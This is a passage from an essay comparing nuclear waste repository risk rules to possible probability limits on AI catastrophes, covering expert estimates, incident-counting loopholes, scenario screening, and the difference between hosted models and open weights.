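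|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.002 | 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 0.005 | 10⁻⁴ |
| D | 0.01 | 10⁻³ |
| E | 0.02 | 10⁻² |
| Mean | 0.0076 | 0.0022 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.001 |

As in the WIPP rule, the regulator averages the probabilities at each size. The model passes for the smaller disaster and fails for the larger one. The assessors' estimates differ by up to a factor of 20 for the smaller disaster and 10,000 for the larger, so the regulator can see that they disagree mostly about the larger one. Koessler and colleagues found that other industries seem to use limits made of several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than limits with a single pair.

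The lower point matters because expected deaths hardly reflect smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2050, a 62 percent chance of 50 deaths contributes 31 expected deaths, while a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity, the figure for slow progress, contributes about 8 million. A developer could greatly increase the chance of smaller disasters without visibly changing its total expected deaths.

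The institute's figures also show that the probability of AI harm may fall slowly as severity rises. Between 50 deaths and 800 million, severity rises about 16 million times, but the probability falls only 12-fold if AI progress is rapid and 62-fold if it is slow. WIPP's rule lowers the allowed probability a hundredfold for a tenfold larger release. If a regulator copied that slope for AI, the limit at the higher severity would decide nearly every case.

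Present risk models cannot produce such a curve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the cyberattack study's results, simulates experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not the variation between good and bad years. The model's output would be the same for a loss of $50 million every year as for a loss of $5 billion once a century, because both average $50 million a year. The paper lists a second layer of simulation, for chance, as a possible extension. It also warns that the approach probably underestimates the total where rare losses are huge, and recommends modelling such losses separately.

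A developer could exploit a definition of disaster that counts each incident separately. Twenty incidents with 45 deaths each would kill 900 people, but none would pass a threshold of 50 deaths. California's SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, whereas *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds up harm over a year. WIPP's rule adds up every release over 10,000 years, so DOE gains nothing by dividing one large release into small ones. An AI rule could remove this loophole by counting total deaths per year.

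The main reason to doubt the design is that its upper point depends on probabilities no one can check. EPA faced the same objection over faults and volcanoes, and raised its limits tenfold partly because of it.

### Where an AI model is unlike a mountain

Geologists can count eight eruptions near Yucca Mountain in 1.8 million years. For AI, the record depends on the kind of harm. Cybercrime leaves plenty of data. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a risk model predicting a tenfold rise in damage would soon be shown wrong if losses stayed flat. Such data make the lower point of a two-point limit testable. The upper point has no record, so estimates of it rest on judgement alone.

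Unlike the rock around a repository, people who attack computer systems respond to what defenders do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, and now increasingly just steals them. The closest parallel in the repository rules is drilling, where EPA gave up on prediction and fixed an assumption. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by fixing an assumed number of groups that try to misuse a model, but attackers would make that assumption outdated much faster than oil companies make EPA's outdated.

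AI models change within months. The best model released in February 2026 completed the 32-step simulated attack in none of ten trials, while a model released that April has since completed it in six of ten. EPA took 16 months to approve two extra panels at WIPP, and an AI model would have several successors during a review that long. Evidence from one model, such as a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without its help, becomes outdated just as quickly.

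The spread of expert opinion also means something different from the spread of model runs. At WIPP, the computer draws inputs at random from documented ranges, so 5 percent of the curves corresponds to a 5 percent probability, given those ranges. In a survey, the share of experts giving a particular answer depends on who replies, and only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023. Experts also read each other's work and may all be wrong in the same direction.

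Each expert's estimate is already a summary of that expert's own uncertainty. An assessor who says 10⁻³ may believe there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 10⁻² and a 90 percent chance that it is practically zero. That assessor's own 95th percentile is 10⁻², and their median is practically zero. Averaging such estimates across experts still gives a mean. Their median or 95th percentile is hard to interpret, because it describes disagreement between experts and leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. This is a further reason to prefer the mean when the estimates come from experts.

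Sweden's repository regulator wants applicants to meet the limit in each possible climate separately, and this approach does transfer to AI. A regulator could apply the limit separately to each pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate for 2050 is 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. If a regulator set a limit of 3 percent and thought the two equally likely, the average would equal the limit, even though the estimate exceeds it only with rapid progress.

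### Screening when nobody knows the frequencies

Analysts of Yucca Mountain leave out natural events that have less than one chance in 100 million of occurring each year. An AI developer applying the same rule would need a probability for every scenario, including those it wanted to leave out. The record of AI use is too short to establish probabilities that low. If there has been no AI-caused catastrophe in four years of widespread use, the rule of 3 ÷ T, where T is the number of years observed, excludes only rates above 0.75 catastrophes a year.

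AI risk modellers already screen scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and keeps those that have been common in the past or seem plausible, plus a few novel ones for variety. The authors admit that this favours familiar scenarios, but think it acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. That is defensible for estimating typical cyber losses, but a limit on catastrophes needs the opposite emphasis, because past data cannot rule out new kinds of attack. The method also assigns zero probability to unmodelled routes to success.

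A developer would also have to apply any cut-off to whole classes of events, as the NRC's rule does. If each of the 560 combinations were a separate event with a yearly probability of just under 10⁻⁵, their probabilities would add up to about 0.0056, more than five times the limit of 10⁻³ in the invented case.

A workable screening rule for AI would probably exclude scenarios for stated reasons rather than because of their estimated probabilities. A developer could leave out a scenario if it can show that some step is impossible, for instance because the model has no access to the system involved. It would publish the list of what it left out and add an allowance for causes nobody has thought of, as Kaplan and Garrick suggested. The size of the allowance would be a guess, but omitting it would also be a guess, that those causes add no risk.

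### Open weights and sealed tunnels

The repository analogy works best when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, which is why *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assigns open weights a higher exposure than public online access. Nobody can recall the copies, so the judgement has to come before release, as it does before DOE seals a repository.

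A government can still suspend access to a released model if the model stays on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It could not have done so if the models' weights had already been public.

The difference affects how much an uncertain estimate matters. Return to the five assessors, and suppose that three months of use would reveal whether the most worried one is right. If so, the developer withdraws the model. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is then about:

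0.25 × 0.0022 + 9.75 × 0.00022 ≈ 0.003

The other four assessors contribute 0.00022 to the mean here. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the same five estimates give a chance of about 0.02, roughly eight times as high. The gap depends on the optimistic assumption that monitoring finds the danger before the catastrophe happens.

A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a looser test for a hosted model, perhaps even the median, if someone monitors the model and can withdraw it. For open weights, the regulator would have to give full weight to the most worried assessor's estimate. WIPP has operated for decades, and EPA can ask for new experiments before the site closes. A developer could create a similar period by hosting a model for some months before publishing its weights.
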